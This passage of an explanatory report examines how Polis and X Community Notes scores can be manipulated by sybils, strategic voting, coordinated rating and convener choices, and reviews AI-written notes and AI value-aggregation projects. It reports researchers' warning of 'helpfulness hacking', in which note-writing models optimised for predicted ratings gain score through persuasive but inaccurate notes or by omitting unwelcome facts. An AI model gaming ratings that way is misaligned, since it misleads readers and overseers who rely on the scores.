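| Product of group approvals | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Simplified note intercept | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.53 |

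The last row uses the simplified Community Notes model, in which the score is the plain average of the two groups' approval rates.

### Why small groups are easy targets

Group tests limit the effect of adding false approvers to the larger group. However many join, A's minimum stays at 10% and its product can't exceed 0.10, while its overall approval would eventually approach 100%. But the same ten people have a large effect if they join the smaller group, because they make up a quarter of its voters and only an eleventh of all participants.

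Blocking a statement takes even fewer people. Adding seven false rejecters to the smaller group brings B's approval there below half, whereas bringing its overall approval below half takes 21. In a group of five where three people approve, adding two false rejecters is enough.

These figures assume that the false participants can get into the group they want to influence. That is difficult if the convener recruits each side through organisations that know their members, and easy if people only have to tick a box. When software assigns people to groups based on their votes, nobody checks whether they belong there.

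Computer scientists call false identities of this kind sybils. According to *Safe Voting* (2020), research on voting rules that sybils cannot affect has mainly produced impossibility results. *Reality-Aware Social Choice* (2017) describes a partial solution of requiring a supermajority for any change to the status quo. The aim is to stop sybils from forcing a change on genuine voters, while still letting genuine voters make a change that sybils oppose. This can work as long as sybils make up less than a third of the electorate.

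That limit follows from simple arithmetic. With 100 real people and ten sybils, a statement could get 60 approvals with support from only half of the real people, so the threshold must be more than 60. With 50 sybils, the threshold must be more than 100 out of 150, and even unanimous approval from the real people would not meet it.

Even well below that limit, sybils can use the supermajority requirement to block a statement that most real people approve. If the ten sybils reject B, its 60 real approvers leave it one approval short of the supermajority, although they are a clear majority of the real people.

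In a group test, the limit applies to each group separately. Fifteen sybils in the smaller group would make up a third of its 45 members, so no threshold for that group could satisfy both aims. Reaching a third of all participants would take 50 sybils.

### Withholding approval

Real participants can also vote strategically. Under overall approval, the minimum or the product, approving a statement never lowers its score as long as the groups stay the same, so someone who cares only about whether that statement passes has no reason to misreport their view. It becomes worthwhile to disapprove of a statement one supports when statements compete, or when a group expects a better offer later.

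Voters who prefer C to B can help C win by withholding their approval of B. Everyone in the smaller group approves C, and 18 of them also approve B. If six of those 18 prefer C and use this tactic, B's approval in their group falls to 40%. C then wins on minimum group approval, with 43%, although nobody has changed their mind. The tactic also works on overall approval, where B and C tie at 60 and one withheld approval puts C ahead.

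If the pass mark is one half, four of B's 18 approvers in the smaller group can make it fail the group test by withholding approval, while it would take 11 people to make it fail on overall approval. The four might hold out until the convener drafts a statement closer to their position. They risk getting no agreed statement, but a group comfortable with the status quo may not mind.

The vote matrix can't distinguish holding out for a new draft from sincere disapproval, because 14 approvals out of 30 look the same whatever the other 16 voters' reasons. If the convener rules out further drafting before the final vote, voters gain nothing by holding out, but people who sincerely object to the wording also lose their chance to fix it.

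When software groups voters by how they vote, even sincere votes can lower a statement's score. Suppose one of A's three supporters in the smaller group also agrees with the larger group so often that Polis moves her there. A's approval in the smaller group then falls from 3 out of 30 (10%) to 2 out of 29 (7%).

### Campaigns against notes

Organised disapproval happens on Community Notes. In March 2025 the Telegram channel Shadow of Ezra asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note on one of its X posts as not helpful. The note corrected a claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and had reached "helpful" status about three hours after someone proposed it. It lost that status about 24 hours later. CJR's *Get Noted* (2025) reports at least 20 other similar requests by this channel or another one.

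The timing fits a successful campaign but does not prove one, since about three in ten displayed notes later disappear. Chuai and colleagues say they cannot clearly separate individual bias, partisan disagreement and coordinated manipulation in their data. They consider ideological or strategic rating a more likely explanation than poor notes, partly because ratings as a whole became more favourable after display. That is weak evidence, since a bridging system is designed to stop a favourable majority from outweighing the other side. Stronger evidence is that opponents' ratings turned negative especially on notes that cited high-quality sources.

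A small number of people can have a large influence even without coordinating. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* covers about 184 million ratings from 1.3 million raters and finds that roughly 20% of the raters gave 80% of the ratings. The most active raters were more polarised and repeatedly rated notes on the same people's posts. When the researchers reran X's algorithm without some of these raters, the set of notes that appeared changed, and the outcome often depended on a few dozen people.

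### Simulated raters

It is hard to measure how many good notes such behaviour suppresses, because nobody knows the true quality of every note. Truong, Wu and colleagues therefore ran X's open-source algorithm on simulated ratings in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025). They created 20,000 notes with known helpfulness and 10,750 raters with known viewpoints and leniency. The number of ratings per person and per note followed the pattern in X's data.

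When 2,000 honest raters each rated 2,000 notes, the algorithm withheld only 1.3% of the helpful ones. With realistic gaps in the ratings, it withheld over 40% in most settings, although every rater was still honest. Missing ratings may not explain the whole difference, because the helpfulness of the notes also varied more in the second set of tests.

The researchers then made some raters deliberately mark down helpful notes. When about 12% of raters did this consistently, the algorithm published no helpful notes. By targeting only notes that leaned one way, about 20% of raters could suppress every helpful note on that side, while notes on the other side appeared as before. Polarisation and a tendency to rate mostly notes from one side both made the system more fragile. Depending on these conditions, it took between 5% and 19% of raters to suppress 90% of the targeted notes.

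X's filter for raters who often disagree with the final results worked when there were few bad raters. Once they exceeded about 12%, they influenced the results so much that they no longer stood out.

On X, 5% of raters would be roughly 58,000 people, since the June 2025 data contained about 1.15 million raters. A campaign against a single note could be much smaller, because it would only need to influence the ratings on that note. In the simulation, the bad raters also knew exactly which notes were helpful, while real ones would have to guess.

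### False agreement across viewpoints

In a 2026 study, Selvam and colleagues, from Stanford and X, tested whether a few coordinated accounts could create a false appearance of agreement between people with different viewpoints. They simulated this on past data from X, using notes less than two weeks old. With fewer than ten ratings, the accounts could lift up to 10.7% of notes with below-median scores over the display threshold, or 7.0% under a narrower assumption about the range of viewpoints the accounts could appear to hold. They could not lift any notes with scores low enough to count as "not helpful" this way. A handful of ratings could also push many displayed notes below the threshold.

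The study tested only the core scoring model, without the other defences that X uses. It also held everything else constant, but a note that appears on X attracts new ratings, which may remove it again. The real success rate could therefore be much lower. But the study's approximate method may overstate how many ratings a manipulator would need.

Four of the seven authors work on X's Community Notes at the AI company xAI, and the lead author is a former intern on the team. These ties helped them deploy a defence before publication, but also give the team an interest in showing that its defences work, so independent tests would be valuable. The authors disclose the connection, and outsiders can check the findings about the core model using X's public code and data.

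### When "not helpful" raises the score

In the earlier case of raters at opposite ends of the scale, a "not helpful" rating raised a note's score, but a "helpful" one would have raised it more. Selvam and colleagues show that a negative rating can occasionally raise a note's score more than a positive one would.

Suppose the global average and everyone's leniency are zero, and ten people at +0.5 on the scale give a note a rating of 1. With the penalties from the 2022 formula, the note's intercept is about 0.42, because the model attributes much of this one-sided support to viewpoint. An eleventh person, at +1, then rates the note.

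| Eleventh person's rating | Note factor | Note intercept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.04 | 0.42 |
| Helpful (1) | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| Not helpful (0) | 0.26 | **0.67** |

If people liked the note because of their viewpoint, someone with a more extreme version of that viewpoint should like it even more. A "not helpful" rating from that person contradicts this explanation. The model then attributes less of the support to viewpoint and more to the note itself, which raises the intercept.

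A rule under which a negative rating helps a note more than a positive one violates positive responsiveness, the condition in May's theorem that support must never count against an option. A person who honestly rates a note unhelpful may help to get it displayed, and could only realise this by knowing how the other raters are spread along the scale.

The effect occurs only when the existing raters are tightly clustered on one side, so it should be rare among notes that reach the public. In the example, X would keep the note hidden whatever its intercept, because it requires support from both sides. Overall approval, the minimum and the product do not have this flaw when the groups are fixed.

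### Defences and their costs

Contributors can normally choose which notes to rate, so a coordinated group can easily concentrate on one. As one defence, X now calculates a second score using only ratings it requested, and withholds the note if the two scores differ too much. If X invited a random 1% of contributors, a group would need about 100 times as many accounts to have the same influence. Selvam and colleagues argue that this need not slow the system down or exclude anyone. But a score from fewer ratings is less precise, so X could sometimes withhold a good note because of chance differences.

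A convener could use the same idea by inviting a random sample of each group to vote alongside an open consultation. If about 10% of the invited members of the smaller group approved A, compared with 33% in the open vote, the convener would have good reason to investigate before publishing the higher figure.

X also looks for accounts whose ratings are suspiciously similar. It may drop their ratings, or recalculate the scores without them to see which notes change most. But honest people with similar views also rate alike, so a strict filter could discard the ratings of a real minority. X separately recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters. Notes that then score too low must wait for more ratings, which limits the influence of very active raters but delays some corrections.

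A note must also have at least four "helpful" ratings from each side of the viewpoint scale to be displayed. This stops either side from getting a note displayed without the other's support, but offers little protection against a group whose accounts appear to be on both sides. It can also keep accurate notes hidden when a subject is divisive. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, examined 1.9 million notes using data on political positions in 13 countries. They conclude that requiring support across parties leaves polarising content with too little moderation.

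Simpler defenses have drawbacks too. X already requires a verified phone number and an account at least six months old. Stricter identity checks would make false accounts harder to create, but would also exclude some genuine contributors. A higher display threshold or a larger minimum number of ratings would make manipulation harder, but would also delay good notes. Truong and colleagues report from earlier research that published notes already took an average of 26 hours to appear.

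Alimohammadi and colleagues would give more weight to consistent raters. In *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) instead propose weighting raters by how closely their ratings follow the estimated quality of notes after the model accounts for viewpoint. Raters whose ratings are unrelated to that quality would have almost no effect on the score. In tests on 45 million ratings from before the 2024 US presidential election, this method needed 26–40% fewer ratings than the existing model to reach the same accuracy. Simulated coordinated attacks also moved the scores of targeted notes much less.

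This defence might speed up notes instead of delaying them, because X would need fewer ratings before showing each one. But the method has no independent measure of quality. It compares raters with an estimate based on everyone's ratings, so a large enough coordinated group could shift the estimate and appear reliable, much as the bad raters did in the simulations by Truong and colleagues.

X publishes its code and, after a 48-hour delay, its ratings, so manipulators can study them as easily as researchers can. Keeping them secret would make manipulation harder to plan, but it would also prevent outsiders from finding flaws or checking whether the defences work. As the Oversight Board points out, community notes also assume a diverse and independent set of contributors who rate in good faith, and secrecy would not ensure that. The Board expects AI to make it easier to create and run networks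 that break this assumption.

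## How can wording and the organiser's choices tilt the result?

A convener can raise a statement's score without faking any votes, sometimes just by rewording it. Suppose statement A proposes capping rent increases at 3% a year, and only 3 of the 30 people in the smaller group approve. If the convener replaces it with "Housing should be affordable", nearly everyone in both groups may approve. The new statement would then score well on every measure, but the convener still wouldn't know whether people want a cap.

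### Do vague statements win more support?

Vague wording could help a statement, because people who share a broad goal can approve it and leave the details for later. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* used Polis data to test the hypothesis that more ambiguous statements win more support across groups.

They define ambiguity as disagreement about what a statement implies in particular cases. For each case, raters answer two questions: does the statement permit this, and does it prohibit this? A rater's judgment is 1 if the statement only permits the case, 0 if it only prohibits it, and ½ if the rater answers yes to both questions or no to both. If m is the average judgment for a case, then:

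disagreement on the case = 4 × m × (1 − m)

A statement's ambiguity is the average disagreement among raters over all the cases. Suppose the statement is "Landlords should charge fair rents" and the case is a landlord who raises the rent by 8% after repairs. If 15 of 30 raters think the statement permits the increase and 15 think it prohibits it, the disagreement is 1, the maximum. If 27 think it permits the increase and 3 think it doesn't, the disagreement is 0.36. The disagreement is also 1 if none of the 30 raters can tell what the statement implies.

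For the Polis test, language models wrote the cases and acted as the raters. The researchers scored the ambiguity of statements from the Taiwanese consultation on Uber and three Austrian consultations on climate policy, comparing between 63 and 133 statements in each. They found no significant correlation between ambiguity and minimum group approval in any of the four datasets. When they compared rankings instead of raw scores, more ambiguous statements tended to have somewhat lower minimum group approval in the Austrian consultation on energy, but not in the others.

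They also looked at a UK experiment in which small groups rated statements drafted by a language model, the Habermas Machine. When statements were more ambiguous, fewer people strongly agreed and more slightly agreed or were neutral, while disagreement changed little. Vague wording seems to have made supporters less enthusiastic without winning over opponents.

These results count against a strong general tendency for vague statements to win, but they could easily miss a moderate one. The simulated raters' ambiguity scores had a rank correlation of only 0.48 with scores from real people, and the researchers checked this on just 20 policies about campus speech. If the true correlation between ambiguity and group approval were 0.30, a measure this noisy would show a correlation of about 0.14, well below the roughly 0.25 needed for statistical significance with 63 statements. A language model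 also translated every statement from Chinese or German, which may have changed how ambiguous some were.

### Platitudes are a separate problem

A platitude is a statement so widely accepted that approval of it gives no information about the matter in dispute. Even a clear statement can be a platitude. "Landlords should not steal from their tenants" is almost unambiguous, and nearly everyone would approve of it, but it wouldn't help anyone set a housing policy.

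The ambiguity score can't reliably identify platitudes. One campus policy in the study reads, "The university affirms its commitment to truth." Its ambiguity is zero if every rater thinks it permits any speech, but 1 if every rater thinks it neither permits nor prohibits the speech in question. The study's results therefore don't show whether platitudes do well on Polis.

High approval on every side doesn't prove a statement is a platitude either. The Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders' demand for an immediate ceasefire and the release of all hostages was specific, yet at least 92% on each side approved it. A better way to check is to have participants vote on a case the statement should help settle. If the people who approve "Housing should be affordable" split evenly over the 3% cap, the convener should report both results.

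### What the convener puts to a vote

Most statements on Polis draw more agreement than disagreement. Gelauff found this for 81.7% of the 21,432 statements with at least ten votes from people other than the author. A convener who reports only that more people agreed with a statement than disagreed therefore tells readers little about how it compares with other statements.

Conveners wrote a median of 23 statements before voting opened. A majority of voters agreed with 70.1% of these opening statements, compared with 84.2% of the approved statements that participants wrote. This suggests that conveners did not favour statements that were easy to agree with.

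Moderation may account for part of this gap. Across the 112 conversations that Gelauff could classify by how many statements people were able to finish, moderators rejected about 45% of participants' statements, although a few large conversations raised this figure. Rejected statements that already had at least ten votes drew 9.3 percentage points less agreement than comparable statements in the same conversation. Removing them makes agreement look higher, even though no statement has gained a vote. For example, if 60 of 100 statements have majority approval and a moderator rejects 20 of the other 40, the share with majority approval rises from 60% to 75%.

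Conveners can also replace a participant's wording with their own. Polis doesn't let them edit statements, so to fix a typo they must reject the original and submit a new version. Gelauff found that 9.8% of the statements conveners added during voting were near-duplicates of a statement a participant had submitted earlier, while 0.2% resembled a later one. Some of these near-duplicates may be harmless corrections and others may change the meaning, but the exported data doesn't show which statements are replacements.

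The choice of statements can affect group scores even if each statement's approval rate stays the same. Polis ignores rejected statements when it forms its groups, so the groups may change if a moderator rejects the statements that divide the two sides. They may also change if the convener adds many statements about an unrelated dispute. In the earlier example, switching to age groups moved statement A from last place to first on both group measures.

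### Which statements people see

Polis picks the next statement for each participant at random, but gives some statements a higher chance than others. Gelauff worked out the weights from the source code:

weight = [(1 − pass rate) × (extremity + 1) × agree rate × newness bonus]²

Extremity is high for statements that separate the groups, so the formula favours divisive statements as well as popular ones. The newness bonus falls from 9 for a statement with no votes to 3 after ten votes. Like the group approvals, the agree rate is smoothed by adding 1 to the agree votes and 2 to the total.

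After ten votes, a statement that everyone agreed with has a smoothed agree rate of 11/12, and one that everyone disagreed with has a rate of 1/12. The ratio is 11, and squaring it gives the first statement 121 times the weight of the second if their extremity is the same. With 20 votes each and equal extremity, a statement with 14 agreements and 6 disagreements has 4.6 times the weight of one with 6 agreements and 14 disagreements.

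This order can make a whole conversation look more harmonious. Suppose 80% of people would agree with one statement and 20% with another. If Polis shows them equally often, half of all votes are agreements. If it shows the popular one five times as often, 70% of votes are agreements. The order inflates the overall share of agreements without directly inflating either statement's approval rate.

Using early votes to decide which statements to show more often can make a statement's approval rate too low. Suppose two statements would each get 60% approval if everyone voted, but by chance the first five voters all agree with one and all disagree with the other. Other things being equal, the first then has 36 times the weight of the second. It will collect many more votes and move back towards 60%, while the second's approval rate may stay too low. Having few votes can instead raise the product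 of group approvals, because smoothing pulls each group's rate towards one half. If two groups each approve a statement at 20%, its product is 0.08 after five votes per group but 0.04 after 50.

Until January 2018, Polis gave every statement an equal chance instead of using the formula, and a software error made it do so again from March 2025 to July 2026. Gelauff suggests using this error as a natural experiment to measure how much the order affects agreement, but doesn't report a result. The order should matter less when a conversation has few statements. In conversations that people could realistically finish, the median participant voted on 93% of available statements, compared with 15% in the others.

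### Approvals that nobody cast

Polis records authors as agreeing with their own statements without asking them to vote. To check whether this is accurate, Gelauff predicted each author's opinion from their votes on similar statements. He had enough data for 6,980 statements, and for 18.5% of them he predicted that the author would disagree. These predictions are rough, so they don't show that 18.5% of the recorded approvals are false. But people may well submit statements they disagree with, to find out what others think or to give the other side's view.

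One automatic approval barely changes the overall rate of a statement with 79 votes, the median in Gelauff's data, but it matters more in a small group. If four people in a group have voted on a statement and none approved, adding the author's automatic approval to that group raises its approval rate from 0% to 20%.

The table compares the effects of all these influences on the score of a single statement.

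| Influence | Overall approval | Group scores |
|---|---|---|
| Wording that appeals to both groups | Rises | Rise |
| Wording that appeals only to the larger group | Rises | Minimum unchanged if the smaller group is the less favourable |
| Adding or rejecting statements so that the groups change | Unchanged | Can rise or fall sharply |
| Showing popular statements more often | No direct effect | Smoothing can raise the product for unpopular statements with few votes |
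| Recording authors as agreeing | Rises slightly | Can rise more, especially with few votes |

### Drafting statements to win support

A convener can also write many versions of a statement and publish the one most likely to score well. De, Bakker and colleagues (2024) automated this for Community Notes in *Supernotes*. On 91% of posts with at least one proposed note, no note had received enough support to appear.

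In their system, a language model combines the notes people have already proposed for a post into 100 new drafts. A second model, trained on 2.1 million real ratings, predicts how a random jury of past raters would rate each draft, given each person's rater factor and leniency. The system runs these predictions through the Community Notes algorithm and picks the draft with the highest score. It excludes drafts that contain opinion or biased language, and drafts with links that weren't in the original notes.

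The researchers compared the winning drafts, called Supernotes, with the best existing notes on 100 posts. The 42 US participants, half left-leaning and half right-leaning, preferred the Supernote 75.2% of the time without knowing which note was which. In a smaller test, participants preferred the Supernote to a randomly chosen draft 61.5% of the time, so choosing the draft with the most predicted support added to the benefit of combining the notes.

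When the researchers ran participants' ratings through the Community Notes algorithm, Supernotes averaged 0.32 and the best existing notes averaged 0.24. Both averages are below the usual display threshold of 0.40, although the test included only posts for which the model had predicted a Supernote score above 0.40. Part of the shortfall may come from the algorithm's penalties for notes with few ratings, since each Supernote had only about five.

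The highest of many predicted scores also tends to be an overestimate. Suppose all 100 drafts deserve a score of 0.30, and the predictions have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest prediction will average about 0.43, although that draft is no better than the others. A convener who picks the draft with the highest prediction should therefore ignore the predicted score and report how real people voted on the final wording.

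### AI-written notes on X

Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, proposed letting AI systems write notes on X while only people rate them. They also suggested using the predicted score to train the model that writes the notes, but warned that this could reward persuasive but inaccurate notes, which they call "helpfulness hacking", or produce a bland, "optimally inoffensive" style. One remedy they suggested is to also reward models for trying new approaches.

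X began admitting AI writers in September 2025. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* found that 24 AI accounts had written 31,464 notes by March 2026. X displayed 18.0% of them, compared with 8.9% of human-written notes. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes, according to the news outlet Indicator.

The largest AI writer belongs to the Community Notes team. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed at every stage to get notes displayed. It predicts which posts are likely to get a successful note, drafts notes with a model trained on past ratings, and filters out drafts that seem unlikely to succeed. After submission, it deletes notes that are doing badly, sometimes after only three ratings. In June 2026 it wrote 41% of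 proposed notes and 52% of displayed ones, while using only 22% of all ratings.

X sets each AI writer's daily limit according to its success rate, which gives all AI writers a reason to write notes that will be displayed. The success rate is the number of displayed notes minus the number rated "not helpful", divided by the number submitted, leaving out undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings. A writer with a rate of 10% can submit 50 notes a day, and one with a rate of 20% can submit 500. This discourages careless notes and saves raters' time, but it also rewards writers for avoiding subjects where people are unlikely to agree.

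By the team's own figures, its system misses some posts where a note would be useful. The largest feed available to it included 73.4% of the posts on which a human-written note was displayed. After the system filtered out posts that it predicted were unlikely to get a successful note, that share fell to 55.8%.

### When a higher score stops meaning a better statement

In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) used 108,169 ratings from X to compare 1,614 notes from their own AI writer with 1,332 human-written notes on the same set of posts. Raters in the middle of the viewpoint scale rated the AI notes about 0.10 higher on a 0-to-1 scale. In the researchers' fitted model, the advantage is similar at −0.5, on the left, but only about 0.01 at +0.5, on the right. The average improvement therefore came mostly from the centre and left.

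X displayed 13.1% of the AI notes and 18.0% of the human notes. But the AI notes usually arrived later and collected fewer ratings, so this comparison is biased against them. When Li and Bakker used only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher, at 0.21 against 0.18.

Raters' reasons help explain the advantage. The table shows how often they chose each reason, averaged over posts with both kinds of note. Raters could choose the first reason only if they found a note at least somewhat helpful, and the others only if they did not find it fully helpful.

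| Reason | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Good sources | 58.2% | 51.2% |
| Argumentative or biased | 15.4% | 22.3% |
| Incorrect | 24.0% | 22.6% |
| Note not needed | 36.6% | 25.7% |

The AI notes did better than human notes on sources and tone, but critics called them incorrect about as often. The two kinds may still have differed in accuracy, because the AI notes had fewer critics and raters can miss errors. The AI notes' sources also had higher average ratings for factual reporting from Media Bias/Fact Check, a site that rates news sources, so the improvement in sources went beyond how the notes sounded. Critics were more likely to call an AI note unnecessary, often because the AI writer had taken a joke or an opinion literally.

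A note can score higher because it has better sources and less argumentative wording, which are real improvements. But a writer can also gain points by leaving out an accurate but unwelcome fact, choosing easier subjects or exploiting raters' mistakes. The score doesn't distinguish these gains from real improvements, so someone needs to check accuracy independently. Miller and colleagues report ratings, speed and display rates for their writer, but no independent accuracy check.

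A statement of values has no equivalent test of accuracy. The convener can instead ask the people who proposed the original whether the new draft still expresses what they meant, and have participants vote on specific cases. Ambiguity and support were not linked in the Polis data, but this offers limited reassurance. People wrote those statements for many reasons, while a model that searches hundreds of drafts for the highest score may find the few vague ones that do win support. If a draft about rents becomes popular only after the model removes the 3% cap, the convener should publish the vote on the cap alongside the draft.

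## How have these measures been used to check AI-aggregated values?

A vote on specific cases matters even more when the approved statements will guide an AI system, because users will ask it questions that no voter considered. In 2023 and 2024, four research projects combined people's views, either with the help of AI or to guide an AI system.

Huang, Liao and colleagues used Polis votes to write a list of principles and then trained a language model on it (*Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024). Konya and colleagues developed their 2023 guidelines for AI assistants from dialogues on Remesh. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues built the Habermas Machine to write joint statements for small groups (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024). Klingefjord and colleagues asked people which of two values is wiser and combined the answers into a "moral graph" (*What are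 human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, 2024).

| Project | Participants | What they judged | Rule for choosing | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | 1,002 US adults | Statements about how an AI should behave | Product of group approvals of at least 0.723 | Average product of 0.64 across 275 statements |
| AI assistant guidelines | About 1,000 US adults in each final vote | A finished policy | No pass mark in the final vote | 75–81% support overall |
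| Habermas Machine | 5,734 UK adults, mostly in groups of five | Drafts of a group statement | Ranked vote | Preferred to a human mediator's draft 56% of the time |
| Moral graph | 500 US adults | Which of two values is wiser | Votes on pairs of values | 89% thought the result fair |

The percentages in the last column are not comparable, because participants answered a different question in each project.

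### A cut-off set by length

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, ran the Polis consultation. Their sample represented US adults by age, gender, income and region. They invited only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilots without this filter had attracted many useless submissions. The votes therefore came from people who already followed the subject.

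Participants contributed 1,127 statements, and moderators kept 275. Some of the statements they removed were duplicates or nonsense, but they also removed "The AI should report illegal activity", because a model trained on written principles could not do that. As a result, the vote did not measure how widely participants held that view.

Polis found two opinion groups, of 708 and 386 people. That makes 1,094 people, 92 more than the study's 1,002 participants. Huang and colleagues do not explain the difference, but Polis may have counted some people twice.

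The researchers ranked the statements by the product of group approvals. They took statements from the top until they had 95 separate ideas, the same number as in a constitution that Anthropic had written for its Claude models. They matched the length because they thought this would make the training more likely to work. The lowest score on the list was 0.723, a cut-off set by the length of the existing constitution and not by a judgement about how much agreement is enough.

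The cut-off was still demanding, because a product of 0.723 requires at least 72% approval in each group, or 85% if the two groups approve equally. But at least half of the 275 statements scored 0.70 or more, so many of those left out also had large majorities in both groups.

Other statements failed because few participants supported them, including those that an AI should be an ordained minister or have emotions. The groups also disagreed about two opposing statements, one that put the common good above individual rights and one that put personal responsibility and liberty above collective welfare. The larger group made up 65% of the participants, so approval from 78% of that group would have given either statement an overall majority without any votes from the smaller group.

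A different measure could also have changed which popular statements were included. The examples in this table are hypothetical, but the group sizes are real.

| Approval in the larger group | Approval in the smaller group | Overall approval | Minimum | Product | Included at 0.723? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 75% | 90% | 75% | 0.74 | Yes |
| 99% | 72% | 89% | 72% | 0.71 | No |
| 86% | 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 | Yes |
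| 84% | 84% | 84% | 84% | 0.71 | No |

If only two of these statements could have been included, choosing by overall approval would have given the first two, choosing by the minimum would have given the last two, and choosing by the product would have given the first and third. Huang and colleagues published the anonymised votes and their code, so anyone can compare the measures on the real statements. Their paper does not report which statements would have been selected under another measure.

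Chance also affected statements near the cut-off. The 38,252 votes average about 139 per statement, of which about 49 would come from the smaller group if both groups voted at the same rate. With so few votes, sampling error could easily move a score of 0.72 up or down by 0.05. The median score was 0.70, so an error of that size could have changed whether many statements met the cut-off.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process involves a kind of majority rule, because the principles most participants chose would govern the model. The objection is too simple, since a majority of all participants was not enough to include a statement. But a principle could be included even if up to 28% of either group did not approve it, and a minority spread across both groups had no separate protection.

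Most statements were much less divisive than this suggests. Huang and colleagues gave each one a polarisation index, which is 1 minus the gap between the share who agreed and the share who disagreed. The median was 0.25, which is the score when 87.5% agree, 12.5% disagree and nobody passes. The researchers hope this means that public input on AI can bridge partisan divides. It may also mean that people easily agree that an AI should be honest, kind and helpful.

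### The group that was not on the list

Konya and colleagues had participants in their final votes read a complete policy, with reasons for and against it, and say whether they supported each clause and the whole. They had used minimum group approval only to select opinions for the first draft. They reported final-vote support in each of the 19 demographic groups, all with at least 100 people.

| Policy | Overall support | Lowest support in any group | Least favourable groups | Support for individual clauses |
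|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 75% | 70% | Women, Black participants, the non-religious, people with no education beyond high school | 63–81% |
| Wars and conflicts | 81% | 75% | Religious people who are not Christian | 76–94% |
| Vaccine information | 78% | 72% | Republicans | 64–95% |

The choice between overall approval and the minimum makes little difference here. Both are well above half for all three policies and never more than six percentage points apart.

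Support for a whole policy can hide objections to parts of it. Only 63% approved the medical clause that tells the AI to share scientific information without offering a diagnosis or treatment advice. At least 12% of participants therefore supported the policy without approving that clause. Another clause, which the team added on the advice of doctors, ranks medical sources by how much the AI should trust them. It had 64% support. Konya and colleagues report only overall support for each clause, so readers can't tell whether a clause failed in one of the groups.

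The bigger problem is that the minimum leaves out a group the researchers measured by asking participants whether they were more excited or more concerned about AI.

| Attitude to AI | Share of US adults in a Pew survey | Share of the sample | Support for the medical policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| More excited than concerned | 10% | 31% | 87% |
| Equally excited and concerned | 36% | 43% | 78% |
| More concerned than excited | 52% | 26% | 54% |

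If the researchers had counted these three attitudes as groups, the lowest support for the medical policy would have been 54% instead of 70%. For a policy about AI, this division is at least as relevant as religion or education. Concerned people were also badly underrepresented, and weighting the three attitudes to match the Pew survey reduces overall support from 75% to about 66%.

Konya and colleagues reported this themselves and warned that true support could be as much as 10% lower in the worst case. Even with that correction, most people supported the policy, but the claim of at least 70% support "in every group" is true only of the groups on their list.

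### Preferring a draft and endorsing it

The Habermas Machine uses language models to write group statements, without dividing participants into opinion groups. Participants first wrote a private opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model then drafted a range of group statements, and a second predicted how each participant would rank them. The system used these predictions to choose which drafts to show, and the participants ranked those themselves. They then wrote criticisms of the top-ranked draft, the models produced new drafts, and the group voted again.

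Both the simulated and the real votes used the Schulze method, a ranked voting rule that compares drafts two at a time. A draft wins if a majority prefers it to each of the others. The method also prevents near-identical drafts from splitting the vote.

This can favour a majority even in a group of five. Suppose three people rank the drafts X, Y, Z and the other two rank them Y, Z, X. X wins because three of the five prefer it to either alternative, although two people put it last. A rule based only on the least satisfied person's ranking would choose Y, which nobody ranks below second.

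In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026), Tessler, Evans and colleagues, the team behind the system, discuss this choice. The rules tried in an earlier system ranged from weighting everyone equally to counting only the most dissatisfied participant. The team notes that a different voting rule could deliberately give minorities more influence.

To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each group the mediator. The mediators had some training and could earn a bonus, but they were not professionals. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. This figure measures preference between two statements, not approval, since a whole group could dislike both and still prefer one. On a rating scale, participants also endorsed the machine's statements more strongly, even after the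 researchers adjusted for those statements being longer.

In about two-thirds of rounds in the main experiments, participants chose the final group statement over their own original opinion as the best expression of their current view. This result comes closer to measuring endorsement and suggests that many participants accepted the statement, but it doesn't show how acceptance differed between the majority and the minority.

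To estimate how much weight minority opinions had in the group statement, Tessler and colleagues converted each text into numbers and placed it on a line between agreement and disagreement with the question. The minority made up 29% of participants on average, and its opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statement. After the criticisms, the weight rose to 0.36. If the majority's opinions were at +1 and the minority's at −1, this increase would move the statement from 0.42 to 0.28, closer to the middle but still on the majority's side.

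This is good evidence that the revisions reflected criticism from the minority. But a statement can move closer to people's views without them approving of it. Outside judges also found that the machine's statements captured the majority view better than the human ones did, but detected no significant difference in whether they included the minority view.

Opinions also changed during the process. The majority gained supporters in 29–32% of rounds and the minority in 20–26%. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous about which side was right rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. The researchers found no sign that reading statements that leaned towards the majority caused this. Still, endorsement at the end reflects both what people already shared and how far their views had moved.

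Such shifts can change whether a position has majority support. The researchers also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51% during the assembly. A convener testing for a majority would have found one only afterward, so the convener's report should give both figures.

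The researchers published their data, so others could recount the ranked votes under a rule that favours the least satisfied participant and see how often a different draft would have won a vote. A recount could not show how the whole process would have ended, because participants would have criticised a different draft and the machine would have written different revisions.

People may also endorse a group statement without sharing a value. Everyone could endorse "Most of us want to lower the voting age, but some think 16-year-olds are too easily influenced", because it describes both sides accurately. Tessler and colleagues accept that people may endorse a statement as a fair account of a disagreement. A convener could use such a statement as a summary, but should not list it as a shared value.

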